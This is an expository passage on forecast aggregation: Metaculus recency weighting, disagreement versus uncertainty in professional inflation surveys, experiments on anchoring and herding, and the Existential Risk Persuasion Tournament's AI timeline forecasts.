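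Because the curve is an average, its variance is again individual uncertainty plus disagreement, both now calculated with the recency weights. A group of forecasters with a third of the weight contributes a third of the probability, however far its dates are from everyone else's. The curve is also too wide when the forecasters are well calibrated and disagree, a weakness that Gneiting and Ranjan identified.

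### How many people the curve represents

The table shows how the formula divides the weight among 1,900 people, slightly more than had answered the general AI question in October 2025.

| Forecasts | Share of the people | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| The newest one | 0.05 percent | 1.2 percent |
| The newest 60 | 3 percent | 51 percent |
| The newest 190 | 10 percent | 90 percent |
| The oldest 950 | 50 percent | 0.0002 percent |

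If Metaculus deleted the older half of these forecasts, nobody could see the difference on the graph. A rough way to express this is the effective number of forecasters, the size of an equally weighted crowd whose average would have the same sampling error. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

effective number = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ²

For 1,900 people, the effective number is about 170. With Metaculus' weights, it is close to 4√N − 6 for a crowd of N people, so it grows slowly. It is about 34 for a crowd of 100, and quadrupling the crowd from 1,900 to 7,600 would only raise it to about 340.

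In the last section's example of 1,800 forecasters, the crowd's median had a sampling error of 0.3 years. The recency weights raise this to about one year. That is still much less than the common error of five years, and the width hardly changes.

This assumes that the newest forecasters are a random sample of the crowd, which they may not be. People who forecast general AI in the week after a major model release probably follow AI news more closely than people who last answered in 2022, and some may have come because the release impressed them. Metaculus shows a headcount in the thousands, but the curve mostly reflects the views of the latest couple of hundred people. The effective number is also too high if those people copied one another, because the calculation assumes that their forecasts are independent.

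### How a burst of newcomers changes the width

Suppose that 1,900 forecasters all centre their curves on 2046, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. A popular podcast then mentions the question, and some of its listeners sign up and submit curves that are all centred on 2030, also with a standard deviation of 3 years. No news has come out, and none of the original forecasters has changed their curve.

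| Newcomers | Share of the people | Share of the weight | Quartiles of the combined curve | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2044 to 2048 | 4 years |
| 20 | 1 percent | 21 percent | 2041 to 2047 | 6 years |
| 60 | 3 percent | 50 percent | 2030 to 2046 | 16 years |
| 200 | 10 percent | 90 percent | 2028 to 2033 | 5 years |

The width quadruples, then falls nearly to its original value. With 200 newcomers, the narrow range around 2030 looks like a new consensus, although nine in ten forecasters on the question still expect 2046.

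Newcomers can also narrow the curve without moving its centre. Suppose the original crowd's combined curve is a bell centred on 2036 with a standard deviation of 8 years, which makes its width about 11 years. If sixty newcomers also centred their forecasts on 2036, but more confidently, with a standard deviation of 3 years, the width would fall to about 6 years.

How long these effects last depends on how many people forecast afterwards. Another 60 forecasts would reduce the first burst's share of the weight from a half to about a quarter, but if nobody else forecast, the 60 podcast listeners would keep their half indefinitely. Newcomers may know something that the earlier crowd did not, and the weights are meant to let such information in quickly. But the formula weights newcomers who have merely heard of the question in the same way.

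### Hidden openings, bots and expiry dates

When a question opens, Metaculus hides the community forecast for a while so that the first few answers don't influence later ones. During the mpox study, it revealed the aggregate once ten people had answered. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) notes that hiding the forecast may limit early groupthink but puts people who answer early at a disadvantage. Anyone who has come to the general AI question in recent years could see the community's median and quartiles before drawing a curve. Finding out whether such people move towards what they see would require checking the record of resolved questions.

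Metaculus also leaves bots out of the community forecast by default. This matters more with recency weights than it would in an equal average, because a bot can easily renew its forecast every day. If 200 bots did so on a question with 1,900 human forecasters, they would hold about nine-tenths of the weight.

Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically after 10 percent of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. On a question open for one year, that takes about five weeks and removes the forecasts of people who have lost interest. On a question open from 2020 to the end of 2199, it takes about 18 years. A forecast from 2020 would then stay in the aggregate until 2038, five years after the crowd's median date for the event as of October 2025. Metaculus lists no maximum period and no exemption for long questions, although users can change the setting in their accounts.

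On such a long question, the recency weights limit the influence of old forecasts, as expiry does on short ones. A forecast from 2020 has almost no weight once a thousand newer ones have come in. The published number of forecasters still includes the person who made it, though, so that number can keep growing while many of the people counted haven't looked at the question for years.

Until November 2024, Metaculus published a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good track records. Metaculus kept the exact algorithm private and usually hid the result until the question closed. According to *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, the forecasting platform INFER also gives more weight to people with the best records, while Good Judgment Open averages only the most recent 40 percent of forecasts.

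With the Metaculus Prediction gone, a newcomer's first forecast outweighs one that an expert with an excellent record entered the day before. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who made an earlier version of this complaint, objecting that a "random person" counts as much as an expert and that experts cannot stake more on what they know. The change also affects which evidence applies to today's curves. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* used the Metaculus Prediction as its crowd forecast for exchange rates, so its results describe a skill-weighted aggregate that readers of the general AI question no longer have.

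## Whether disagreement tracks uncertainty among professional economic forecasters

Visitors to Metaculus cannot see how much of a curve's width comes from disagreement, but economists can work this out for inflation forecasts. In three long-running surveys, the same professionals repeatedly give both a single best number and a full distribution, and official statistics later show how far off they were. Most other economic forecasts are single numbers, and people who have nothing else often use the scatter of those numbers to measure uncertainty. Economists can use the three surveys to test directly whether scatter is a good measure.

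### Three surveys and their forms

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. Its panel has averaged about 40 people since then, according to Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) in *Surveys of Professionals*. The European Central Bank started its survey in 1999 and asks about inflation, growth and unemployment. The Bank of England's survey began in 1996 and covers City firms, academic institutions and consultancies, mostly in London. In *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters' Uncertainty*, Boero, Smith and Wallis (2014) studied its 27 rounds from May 2006 to November 2012, in which just over twenty people typically gave forecasts one, two and three years ahead.

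In all three surveys, forecasters divide 100 percent probability among a given set of ranges, such as inflation between 2 and 2.5 percent. Researchers use these probabilities to measure spread, but the survey's format can distort the result. The lowest and highest ranges have no outer limit, so a forecaster who expects an extreme outcome has to put most of her probability in one range and looks very certain. In early 2009, many euro area forecasters put a large share of their probability in the lowest range, growth of minus 1 percent or less. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, dropped that round of growth forecasts because it made forecasters look confident during a financial crisis.

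A change in a survey's questionnaire can also look like a change in forecasters' views. The US survey halved the width of its inflation ranges in 2014, and Vansteenberghe shows that this explains a break in the data that could be mistaken for an effect of the Federal Reserve's 2012 announcement of an inflation objective. Rounding by forecasters adds some noise. Nearly two-thirds of the almost 18,000 probabilities in the Bank of England survey were multiples of five, which Boero and colleagues take as a sign that forecasters are unsure of their own probabilities.

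### The term that disagreement leaves out

Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) were the first to measure disagreement and uncertainty separately, using the US survey. They argued that whether the scatter of single-number forecasts can stand in for uncertainty is a question "best answered by direct measurement and testing" (quoted in Krüger and Nolte, *Disagreement versus Uncertainty*, 2015). They found a modest positive association between the two.

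Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, explained why the two should come apart. They used the split between common and personal error introduced earlier, with c for the common part, from shocks that hit everyone's forecast, and pᵢ for forecaster i's personal part. If the two are unrelated, their variances add up:

variance of her error = variance of c + variance of pᵢ

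Since the common part can't push forecasts apart, the variance of the forecasts in a large panel is about the average variance of pᵢ, provided the personal parts are independent of one another. Averaging the last equation over all forecasters gives

uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the common shocks

Uncertainty here means the expected squared error of a typical forecaster. It is at least as large as the disagreement among forecasters, and how much larger depends on events that haven't happened yet.

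Disagreement leaves out the uncertainty from shocks common to all forecasters, which grows with the horizon because more shocks can arrive before the outcome. Suppose that common shocks add a variance of 0.1 each quarter and that disagreement stays at 0.1. Uncertainty is the sum of disagreement and the accumulated shock variance. For a forecast one quarter ahead, it is 0.2, and disagreement makes up half of it. Eight quarters ahead, it is 0.9, and disagreement makes up a ninth. If the economy then becomes unstable and the variance of the quarterly shocks doubles, uncertainty at eight quarters rises to 1.7 while disagreement stays at 0.1.

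Disagreement often grows with the forecast horizon too. Krüger and Nolte report that in the US survey of early 2011, forecasts of the interest rate on three-month government bonds ran from 0.05 to 0.33 percent for the current quarter and from 0.15 to 2.5 percent for a year later. The forecasters knew the current rate but disagreed about how long the Federal Reserve would keep it low.

To find the missing term, an analyst must estimate the likely size of the common shocks. Lahiri and Sheng prefer to do this with GARCH models, which estimate current volatility from the size of recent surprises, rather than with the squared errors of the average forecast. Both methods require a long series of outcomes.

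### When old information makes forecasters agree

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) models a case in which disagreement and uncertainty move in opposite directions. Forecasters share the same model of a changing quantity and see its exact value from time to time, but on different dates. Between these observations, the quantity tends to drift back to a long-run average, so forecasters with old information all move their estimates towards that average.

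The table applies their formulas to two forecasters whose latest observations are two periods apart. It uses the settings from their simulation, in which 85 percent of any gap from the average carries over to the next period and new shocks have a variance of 1.

| Age of the two forecasters' information | Variance each should report | Expected squared gap between their forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 periods | 0 and 1.72 | 1.72 |
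| 4 and 6 periods | 2.62 and 3.09 | 0.47 |
| 10 and 12 periods | 3.46 and 3.53 | 0.07 |

In every row, the variance of the forecaster with older information equals the other's variance plus the gap. This is the Lahiri and Sheng equation again, and the missing term is the shocks that neither forecaster has seen. In the last row, both forecasters know almost nothing about the current value, yet they nearly agree.

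Shrestha and colleagues call this stale consensus. It depends on the quantity drifting back to an average. If the quantity instead follows a random walk, with no tendency to return, each forecaster keeps predicting the last value she saw. The expected gap between the two forecasts then stays the same as their information ages, while the uncertainty of both keeps growing.

### Tests on the surveys

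Giordani and Söderlind (2000), in *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, took a fairly favourable view of disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty. They fitted a normal distribution to each forecaster's probabilities in the first-quarter rounds of the US survey from 1969 to 1999. They measured disagreement as half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles of forecasters' central estimates, which limits the influence of outliers. Over time, disagreement had a correlation of 0.85 with the standard deviation of the pooled distribution and 0.46 with the median forecaster's own standard deviation. In a revision with data to 2001, they concluded that disagreement was a better proxy for uncertainty than earlier work had suggested.

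The 0.85 correlation between disagreement and pooled variance is weaker evidence than it looks, because disagreement is one of the variance's two components and would be correlated with it even if individual uncertainty never changed. The 0.46 correlation between disagreement and individual uncertainty is the fairer test, so one accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. Some of that fifth may come from inflation. Both series had a correlation of just over 0.5 with the latest inflation rate, so both rose in the 1970s and fell later.

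Rich and Tracy reached the opposite conclusion from the European survey, using one-year-ahead forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from 1999 to 2017. Earlier studies had compared averages for the whole panel, but Rich and Tracy compared each forecaster's uncertainty in each round with that forecaster's average distance from the others' forecasts. The link between the two was too small to matter economically. It was no stronger in the calm years before the global financial crisis than in the volatile years after it, although the Lahiri and Sheng model implies a stronger link in calm times.

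Disagreement tracked uncertainty poorly because uncertainty differed mostly between forecasters and hardly changed over time. Some forecasters gave wide distributions in nearly every round. Disagreement differed mostly between rounds, rising and falling with the news as forecasters moved further apart or closer together as a group.

Boero and colleagues found the same kind of habit in London. When they ranked forecasters by stated uncertainty in each round, people tended to keep their places. The researchers compare this to the lasting optimism or pessimism that others had found in single-number forecasts. Because of this habit, the average stated width also depends on who replies. Suppose ten members of a panel always report a standard deviation of 0.5 points and ten others always report 1. Their average variance is 0.625. If five of the less confident ten skip a round, it falls by a fifth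 to 0.5, although nobody has become more certain.

Much of the conflict between the two camps arises because they asked different questions. Giordani and Söderlind asked whether years of high disagreement were also years of high uncertainty, while Rich and Tracy asked whether forecasters whose predictions differ more from the others' are less certain. On the second question, the US and European results are similar. In Giordani and Söderlind's US sample, the correlation between a forecaster's stated uncertainty and her distance from the median forecast was only 0.02 in an average year.

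Some of the remaining difference comes from how disagreement is measured. Giordani and Söderlind's method gives an average disagreement variance of 0.35, compared with 0.66 for the ordinary variance, which counts outliers in full. They suspect that the ordinary measure explains the large swings in disagreement that Zarnowitz and Lambros saw. Giordani and Söderlind's method also has critics, because many forecasters assign probabilities to only one or two ranges, and two points are too few to determine a bell curve.

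The period studied matters even more. The Bank of England's earlier data came from what its governor called the "nice" years, when inflation stayed between 1.9 and 3.2 percent and disagreement revealed little about uncertainty. When Boero and colleagues included the financial crisis, they found a strong positive correlation, mainly because disagreement and uncertainty both jumped in the first survey rounds of the crisis. Small changes in disagreement still revealed little about uncertainty.

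### Euro area inflation at the target and above it

The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023 gave researchers a much larger jump to study. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) uses 109 rounds of the European survey, up to the second quarter of 2026. It fits straight lines to individual uncertainty and disagreement on either side of the central bank's 2 percent target. The table gives the values on those lines at average forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 percent.

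| Average inflation forecast | Average individual variance | Disagreement | Individual share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.39 | 0.15 | 72 percent |
| 2 percent (the target) | 0.38 | 0.04 | 91 percent |
| 3 percent | 1.24 | 1.07 | 54 percent |

When expected inflation is at the target, individual uncertainty makes up nine-tenths of the pooled variance, compared with 73 percent across the whole survey. Someone who had only the single-number forecasts would see near-perfect agreement and miss almost all the uncertainty. When expected inflation drops to 1 percent, disagreement roughly quadruples but individual uncertainty does not change. Above the target, disagreement and individual uncertainty both rise steeply, which explains why they are strongly correlated in a sample that includes the inflation surge but may be uncorrelated in one limited to quieter years.

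The last row seems to contradict Lahiri and Sheng. Individual uncertainty minus disagreement falls from 0.35 at the target to 0.17 at 3 percent, which would mean that common shocks became smaller during an energy crisis. More likely, forecasters did not widen their distributions enough. Vansteenberghe estimates that outcomes justified an increase of about 1.5 for each point above the target, but forecasters reported 0.86. With 1.5, the difference would more than double, from 0.35 to about 0.8. This figure is rough because the steep part of the lines depends heavily on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when many forecasters put much of their probability in the open top range.

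### How often the outcome fell inside the range

Overprecision is the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow, so the truth falls outside them more often than it should. The surveys make it measurable because each range can later be compared with the outcome. Giordani and Söderlind drew ranges around the panel's average inflation forecast for each year from 1969 to 1999, using three measures of spread, and counted how often actual inflation fell inside.

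| Intended coverage | Median forecaster's own spread | Pooled spread | Scatter of central estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 84 percent | 90 percent | 61 percent |
| 90 percent | 81 percent | 90 percent | 55 percent |
| 80 percent | 68 percent | 84 percent | 39 percent |
| 66 percent | 35 percent | 58 percent | 29 percent |

Ranges built from disagreement alone were far too narrow, as expected if disagreement is only a lower bound on uncertainty. Ranges based on the median forecaster's own spread did better but were still too narrow. Assuming a normal distribution, the second column implies that the true spread was 1.25 to 2 times the stated one, depending on the row.

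The shortfall is worse than these figures suggest because the panel's average forecast is more accurate than a typical member's. In Giordani and Söderlind's data, the median individual variance averaged 0.52 and disagreement averaged 0.35. If the forecasters had reported their uncertainty accurately, the average forecast would have contained only the error they shared, with a variance of about 0.17. Their 66 percent ranges, drawn around that average, would then have contained the outcome in about nine years out of ten, but they contained it in about one year out of three.

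*The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017) cites two other studies that point to overconfidence, one by Kenny and colleagues (2015) on the European survey and one by Diebold and colleagues (1999) on the US survey. It also cites Clements (2014), who argued that the US forecasters are overconfident at horizons of a year or more but underconfident at short ones. One would expect this pattern from forecasters who widen their ranges too little as the horizon grows.

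The pooled spread came closest to its intended coverage in all four rows. In theory it should have been too wide, but the individual forecasters' ranges were too narrow, which roughly offset the disagreement that pooling added. Giordani and Söderlind explain the wider range by comparing it to getting different diagnoses from two doctors, which leaves a patient unsure however certain each doctor is. They add that the argument fails if each doctor has already allowed for what the other might know. In the US survey, the forecasters evidently hadn't allowed for enough.

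Disagreement and stated uncertainty also differ as guides to accuracy. Rich and Tracy found that most of the variation in accuracy came from the date of the survey, because some periods were hard for everybody. Within a round, people whose forecasts were further from the others' were less accurate. Those who reported more uncertainty did not make worse single-number forecasts, so a narrow distribution did not indicate a better forecaster. Disagreement may also help predict the size of future errors. Krüger and Nolte used the changing scatter of single-number forecasts to build distributions for US growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates, and a version with only one adjustable setting performed well.

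### Forecasters with a reason to stand out

All these comparisons assume that forecasters report what they believe. Individual answers in the US and European surveys are anonymous, which Clements and colleagues suggest may discourage strategic reporting. They also note that a forecaster may care about something other than a good score. For example, if she wants the outcome to fall comfortably inside her range, she would report a wider distribution than the one she believes.

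A financial analyst who publishes under her own name has other incentives. She may stay close to the consensus to avoid being wrong alone, or exaggerate her differences from it because an analyst who is right alone gets noticed. If every analyst exaggerated her difference from the consensus on a company's profits by half, publishing 6 percent instead of 4, for example, the variance of the published forecasts would be 2.25 times that of their beliefs, though none of them would be less certain. Caution about their reputations can likewise reduce disagreement among named analysts without making them more certain.

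### From inflation to AI timelines

The Lahiri and Sheng equation applies to any quantity that many people forecast, including the year in which general AI arrives. The common shocks here would include an unexpected breakthrough, a war that cuts off the supply of chips, or a new limit on present methods. Because the forecasts run over years or decades, the variance from these shocks could be very large, and close agreement on a date would be weak evidence that it is small. Disagreement is still a rough lower bound on uncertainty, provided that forecasters' individual errors are independent and they report their real beliefs.

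For inflation, analysts can use decades of forecast errors to estimate the part of uncertainty that disagreement leaves out. General AI has no such record, so nobody can fit a volatility model or check how often outcomes fell within the forecast ranges. Economists also forecast an index that a statistical office publishes on a fixed schedule, and the wording of their questions still causes confusion. Giordani and Söderlind admit that they misread the US inflation question for some time. It asks about the average price level in one year compared with the year before, not the rise in prices during the year. The definition of general AI leaves far more room for different readings, so some of the disagreement over dates may come from forecasters defining it differently.

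Forecasts of general AI are probably overprecise too, though the evidence comes from economic forecasts with horizons of a few years at most. Economists still give ranges that are too narrow even though they get a result every quarter, and people who forecast general AI have had no result to correct them. The size of the bias could be quite different, since economists fill in boxes on a form and Metaculus users stretch a curve whose tails come from a formula. In the US survey, the pooled range was about right because disagreement between forecasters happened to make up for their narrow individual ranges, which may not happen for general AI.

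Lasting differences between confident and cautious forecasters probably affect the width more on Metaculus than in a survey. The economic panels change slowly, and the published average counts each member equally. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a run of habitually confident newcomers can determine the width.

Stale consensus is harder to apply to AI forecasts, because the model assumes a long-run average that forecasters fall back on, and the arrival date of general AI has no known average. Forecasters who haven't followed the field for a while might still fall back on a shared default, such as a well-known published date. Their forecasts would then look alike for the same reason as in the model.

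## Experiments on anchoring and herding

Forecasters with old information can agree because they fall back on the same default, or because they have seen one another's answers, which narrows the pooled curve the same way good evidence would. Psychologists and economists can measure how much of the agreement comes from copying by running experiments that control what each person sees.

### How a sensible crowd can stop learning

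Suppose urn A holds two light balls and one dark, and urn B holds one light and two dark. An experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin and doesn't reveal which. People then take turns drawing a ball, looking at it in private, putting it back and guessing aloud which urn it came from. A correct guess earns money.

Ann draws a light ball, which makes the probability of urn A two-thirds, and she says "A". Bill hears her and also draws a light ball, which raises the probability to four-fifths, so he says "A" too. Carla draws a dark ball. If she assumes that Bill would have trusted his own ball in a tie, she can work out that he and Ann both drew light ones. Her dark ball cancels one of theirs, which leaves a probability of two-thirds for A, so she says "A" against her own evidence. Because she would have said the same with a light ball, Dan learns nothing from her answer. He and everyone after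 him are in the same position as Carla. Economists call this an information cascade.

Ann and Bill both draw the misleading colour with probability 1/9 and the right colour with probability 4/9. If their colours differ, their guesses cancel and the next two people start afresh. The group therefore eventually settles on the wrong urn one time in five, even if a thousand people answer. If 101 people each guessed from their own ball alone, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. An outsider who treated the answers in a cascade as independent would be almost certain of an urn that has only an 80 percent chance of being right.

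Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran a game of this kind with paid volunteers. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow the others. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and again saw substantial cascades in an added version that rewarded conformity. Participants in that version were in a position similar to that of a financial analyst who publishes forecasts under their own name and fears being wrong alone.

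A cascade this pure happens only when people give coarse answers. If people announced probabilities, Carla would say 67 percent after a dark ball and 89 percent after a light one, and Dan could work out her evidence from her answer. Forecasters on Metaculus draw whole curves, so in principle each curve reflects what its author knows. But a newcomer sees only the combined curve, and can't tell how much of it comes from separate evidence and how much from people who had looked at the same curve. Metaculus hides the combined curve when a question opens, but this keeps only the first few answers from being influenced by it.

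### Anchors, and numbers worth following

People also move towards numbers that contain no evidence. In a 1974 demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 among those who saw the 10 and 45 among those who saw the 65. Anchoring has held up well in replications. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions, including one about the height of Mount Everest, with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and again found large effects.

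Anchors can affect forecasts too. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a survey of the public. People who gave the risk of human extinction as odds, such as one in a million, put it about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave a percentage. One reader attributed the gap to anchoring, arguing that a percentage scale draws people to numbers between 1 and 99. Others suspected that the sample probabilities given with the question had caused it. An employee of the institute thought that experienced forecasters would be less susceptible.

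Unlike a wheel of fortune, a crowd forecast contains evidence, so moving towards it is often sensible. In the earlier example of a large crowd with a common error, a typical member's date is off by about 11 years and the crowd's average by about 5, so anyone with no special knowledge should adopt the average. If everyone does so, each person's typical error falls by more than half. But the average is as wrong as before, and the only visible sign that the forecasters could be wrong, their disagreement, has disappeared.

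Researchers can separate the influence of a published number from people's own views by asking them the same question before and after showing them the number. In *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, people in Argentina answered 20 factual questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then answered again with a reference answer on the screen. A forecasting platform could run a similar test by hiding the community forecast from a random half of the people who answer a question on the same day. Comparing Metaculus forecasts made before and after the community forecast is revealed is a poor substitute, because the later forecasters have also seen more news.

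### Estimates that converge without improving

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, ran such a comparison with factual questions. They recruited 144 students in Zurich and seated them in groups of 12, with each student in an isolated cubicle. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. They learned nothing about the others' answers on two questions, saw the group's average after each round on another two, and saw everybody's individual estimates on the remaining two.

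An estimate within 10 percent of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, with smaller payments for estimates up to 40 percent away. All five estimates counted toward the students' earnings, and they received nothing extra for agreeing with the group. The students also rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after their first and last estimates.

Most guesses were too low and a few were far too high. The true number of murders was 198, the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838, and the median was 170. The researchers therefore measured spread and error on a logarithmic scale, where the average guess was 174. They also excluded four "fun moves", absurdly large guesses that students had entered to make the group's average or the graph jump.

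Seeing others' estimates greatly reduced the spread within groups but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. Among students who did not see them, the spread and the error stayed almost the same. Lorenz and colleagues also scored how central the truth was among the 12 estimates. A group scored 6 if half of the estimates lay on each side of the truth, and 0 if all lay on one side. Seeing others' estimates lowered the score by about one point, which put the truth about one estimate closer to the edge of the group. It also raised students' confidence compared with those who did not see others' estimates.

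The students' extra confidence was partly justified. The earlier identity for squared errors implies that the typical individual becomes more accurate when disagreement shrinks and the error of the group's average stays the same. But an outsider would be wrong to take the close agreement as a sign that the group's answer had improved. If the students had drawn forecast curves, higher confidence would presumably have narrowed each curve while convergence brought the centres together, so a linear pool would have narrowed for both reasons.

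Three findings complicate this result. Groups that saw the average became slightly more accurate, apparently because the ordinary average was far too high and pulled up guesses that were mostly too low. Groups that saw no information about others' guesses started with a wider spread than the other groups, perhaps because students who expected others to see their numbers guessed more cautiously. The harm was smaller on easier questions.

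### When exchange improves the average

If everyone moves towards the average by the same fraction, the average does not change. The average can become more accurate only if people with better estimates move less than the rest. Suppose three people estimate the calories in a 500-calorie meal. Their average is 660, and those who revise move halfway to it.

| | Estimates | Average | Error of the average | Highest minus lowest |
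|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 480, 800, 700 | 660 | 160 | 320 |
| Everyone revises | 570, 730, 680 | 660 | 160 | 160 |
| The most accurate person holds firm | 480, 730, 680 | 630 | 130 | 250 |
| The least accurate person holds firm | 570, 800, 680 | 683 | 183 | 230 |

After the exchange, the estimates move closer together in all three cases, but the average improves in only one. The last row is the dangerous case because the estimates move closer together while their average moves further from the truth.

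Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, argued that exchanging estimates often improves a group's average, because people with accurate estimates tend to revise less. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, where everyone had an equal voice, a centralised network, where one person had far more influence than the others, or a control group. Participants did estimation tasks, such as estimating calories. Exchange improved the group's average in the decentralised networks but could worsen it in the centralised ones, where the group drifted towards the central person's estimate. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

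This doesn't fully settle the matter, because the students in Zurich had equal voices too, and their averages barely improved. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those of Lorenz and Becker, and traced much of the conflict to how people's first guesses were distributed. They describe a group's final estimate as

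final estimate = ω × (central person's first guess) + (1 − ω) × (average of all first guesses)

where ω runs from 0, when everyone counts equally, to 1, when one person decides. Suppose nine people guess 100, one guesses 10,000 and the truth is 150. The plain average is 1,090. If a randomly chosen person has a central position with ω at one-third, the final estimate falls to 760 nine times out of ten, since the central person is probably one of the nine. In the data, centralised influence did better on questions where a few first guesses were extremely high, and decentralised influence did better where guesses followed something closer to a bell curve.

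The starting point also matters in other experiments and models. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a simple model to reproduce an earlier experiment, and concluded that a crowd's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether influence helps. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found that groups did badly on questions that people tend to answer confidently but wrongly, and that most of the learning came from participants who had admitted they were undecided. The mechanism that Becker and colleagues rely on fails on such questions, because the people who hold firm are no longer the accurate ones.

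Exchange among forecasters should therefore improve a forecast when people know roughly how good their own information is and nobody dominates. It should narrow the forecast without improving it when forecasters share a mistake or can't judge their own accuracy. AI timelines look closer to the second case, since nobody has had feedback on a date for general AI, and a few well-known forecasts reach almost everyone who answers these questions. Correcting extreme guesses also helps less here, because one person who expects general AI in 2190 barely moves the median of a linear pool.

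### Learning or herding

If a spread narrows because forecasters are learning, the error of the crowd's forecast should fall too. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six judged proportions over three rounds, and the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale of 100. This drop is not enough to show learning, because individual errors would also fall if everyone merely moved towards an average that never improved.

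A better check compares widths with outcomes across many resolved questions. Suppose the quartiles of a platform's forecasts are 10 years apart on average, and half of the outcomes fall between them. Forecasters then begin to see one another's answers, and the average distance shrinks to 5 years. If half of the outcomes still fall inside, the forecasters have learned enough to justify the narrower range. If their errors haven't changed, only about a quarter will fall inside. Partial learning, probably the usual case, would give a figure in between.

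For a single unresolved question, a reader has only indirect signs of whether forecasts narrowed because of new information or herding. Narrowing after major news is easier to justify than narrowing in a quiet month. Forecasts from people who answered without seeing the crowd's are also a useful comparison, because a herd's forecasts should be noticeably closer together. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how influence in a biased crowd concentrates estimates around the wrong value and creates an appearance of agreement. It proposes using differences in how strongly people resist influence to get a better estimate.

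### What factual questions leave out

The number of murders in Switzerland in 2006 was fixed, and no news about it arrived between rounds, so any change in the students' answers came from the other students or from thinking again. Over several years, forecasters of general AI also see new models and research, so some of them converge because of the evidence, some because of each other, and often because of both.

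The students' first guesses were also independent. People who forecast AI have read much of the same material before they visit a platform, so hiding the community forecast can't make their forecasts independent. The students learned the right answer within minutes and earned money for being close to it, whereas someone who forecasts an event in 2050 may never find out whether they were right.

Lorenz and colleagues expected herding to be even stronger on matters with no settled answer, but did not test this. They also pointed out that long-range predictions can change the outcome, as when a pessimistic climate forecast prompts political action. Predicting an early date for general AI could likewise attract investment that brings it forward, whereas estimating the length of the Swiss border cannot change that length.

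### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament under conditions much closer to those of AI forecasting. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments on short-range questions, and 80 experts, 32 of whom worked on AI. They forecast the chances of catastrophe and extinction from AI, nuclear war and disease, along with many shorter-range developments.

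The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read a summary of another team's forecasts and reasons. The organisers offered prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because they could not wait until 2100 to pay out on the long-range questions, they rewarded participants on those questions for predicting what others would forecast.

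By the end, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The gap was widest for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants, even among the most active, had changed their minds.

Superforecasters and AI experts also gave different dates for advanced AI. The question asked when a single system would be able to answer expert questions, solve programming problems, quickly learn an old Atari game and pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a human. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives a median of 2060 for superforecasters, with a 90 percent range of 2035 to 2120, and a median of 2046 for AI experts, with a range of 2029 to 2100.

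Over the tournament, the standard deviation of median dates fell by 38 percent among the superforecasters and rose by 35 percent among the AI experts. On a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that AGI exists, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42 percent and the experts' tripled. The expert figures are fragile, because only nine AI experts answered the first question and five answered the second. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and a spread can change because of who leaves even if nobody changes their mind.

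Discussion thus brought superforecasters closer to one another but not to the experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence of what they already believed, as people can do when feedback is unlikely to embarrass them. People who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were.

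Participants gave more practical explanations for the groups' failure to converge. Several recalled that by the time the two groups met, the tournament had gone on for months and people were losing interest. One described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and replies that often took more than a week. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated topics. The failure to converge is therefore weak evidence that the groups would still disagree after a better discussion.

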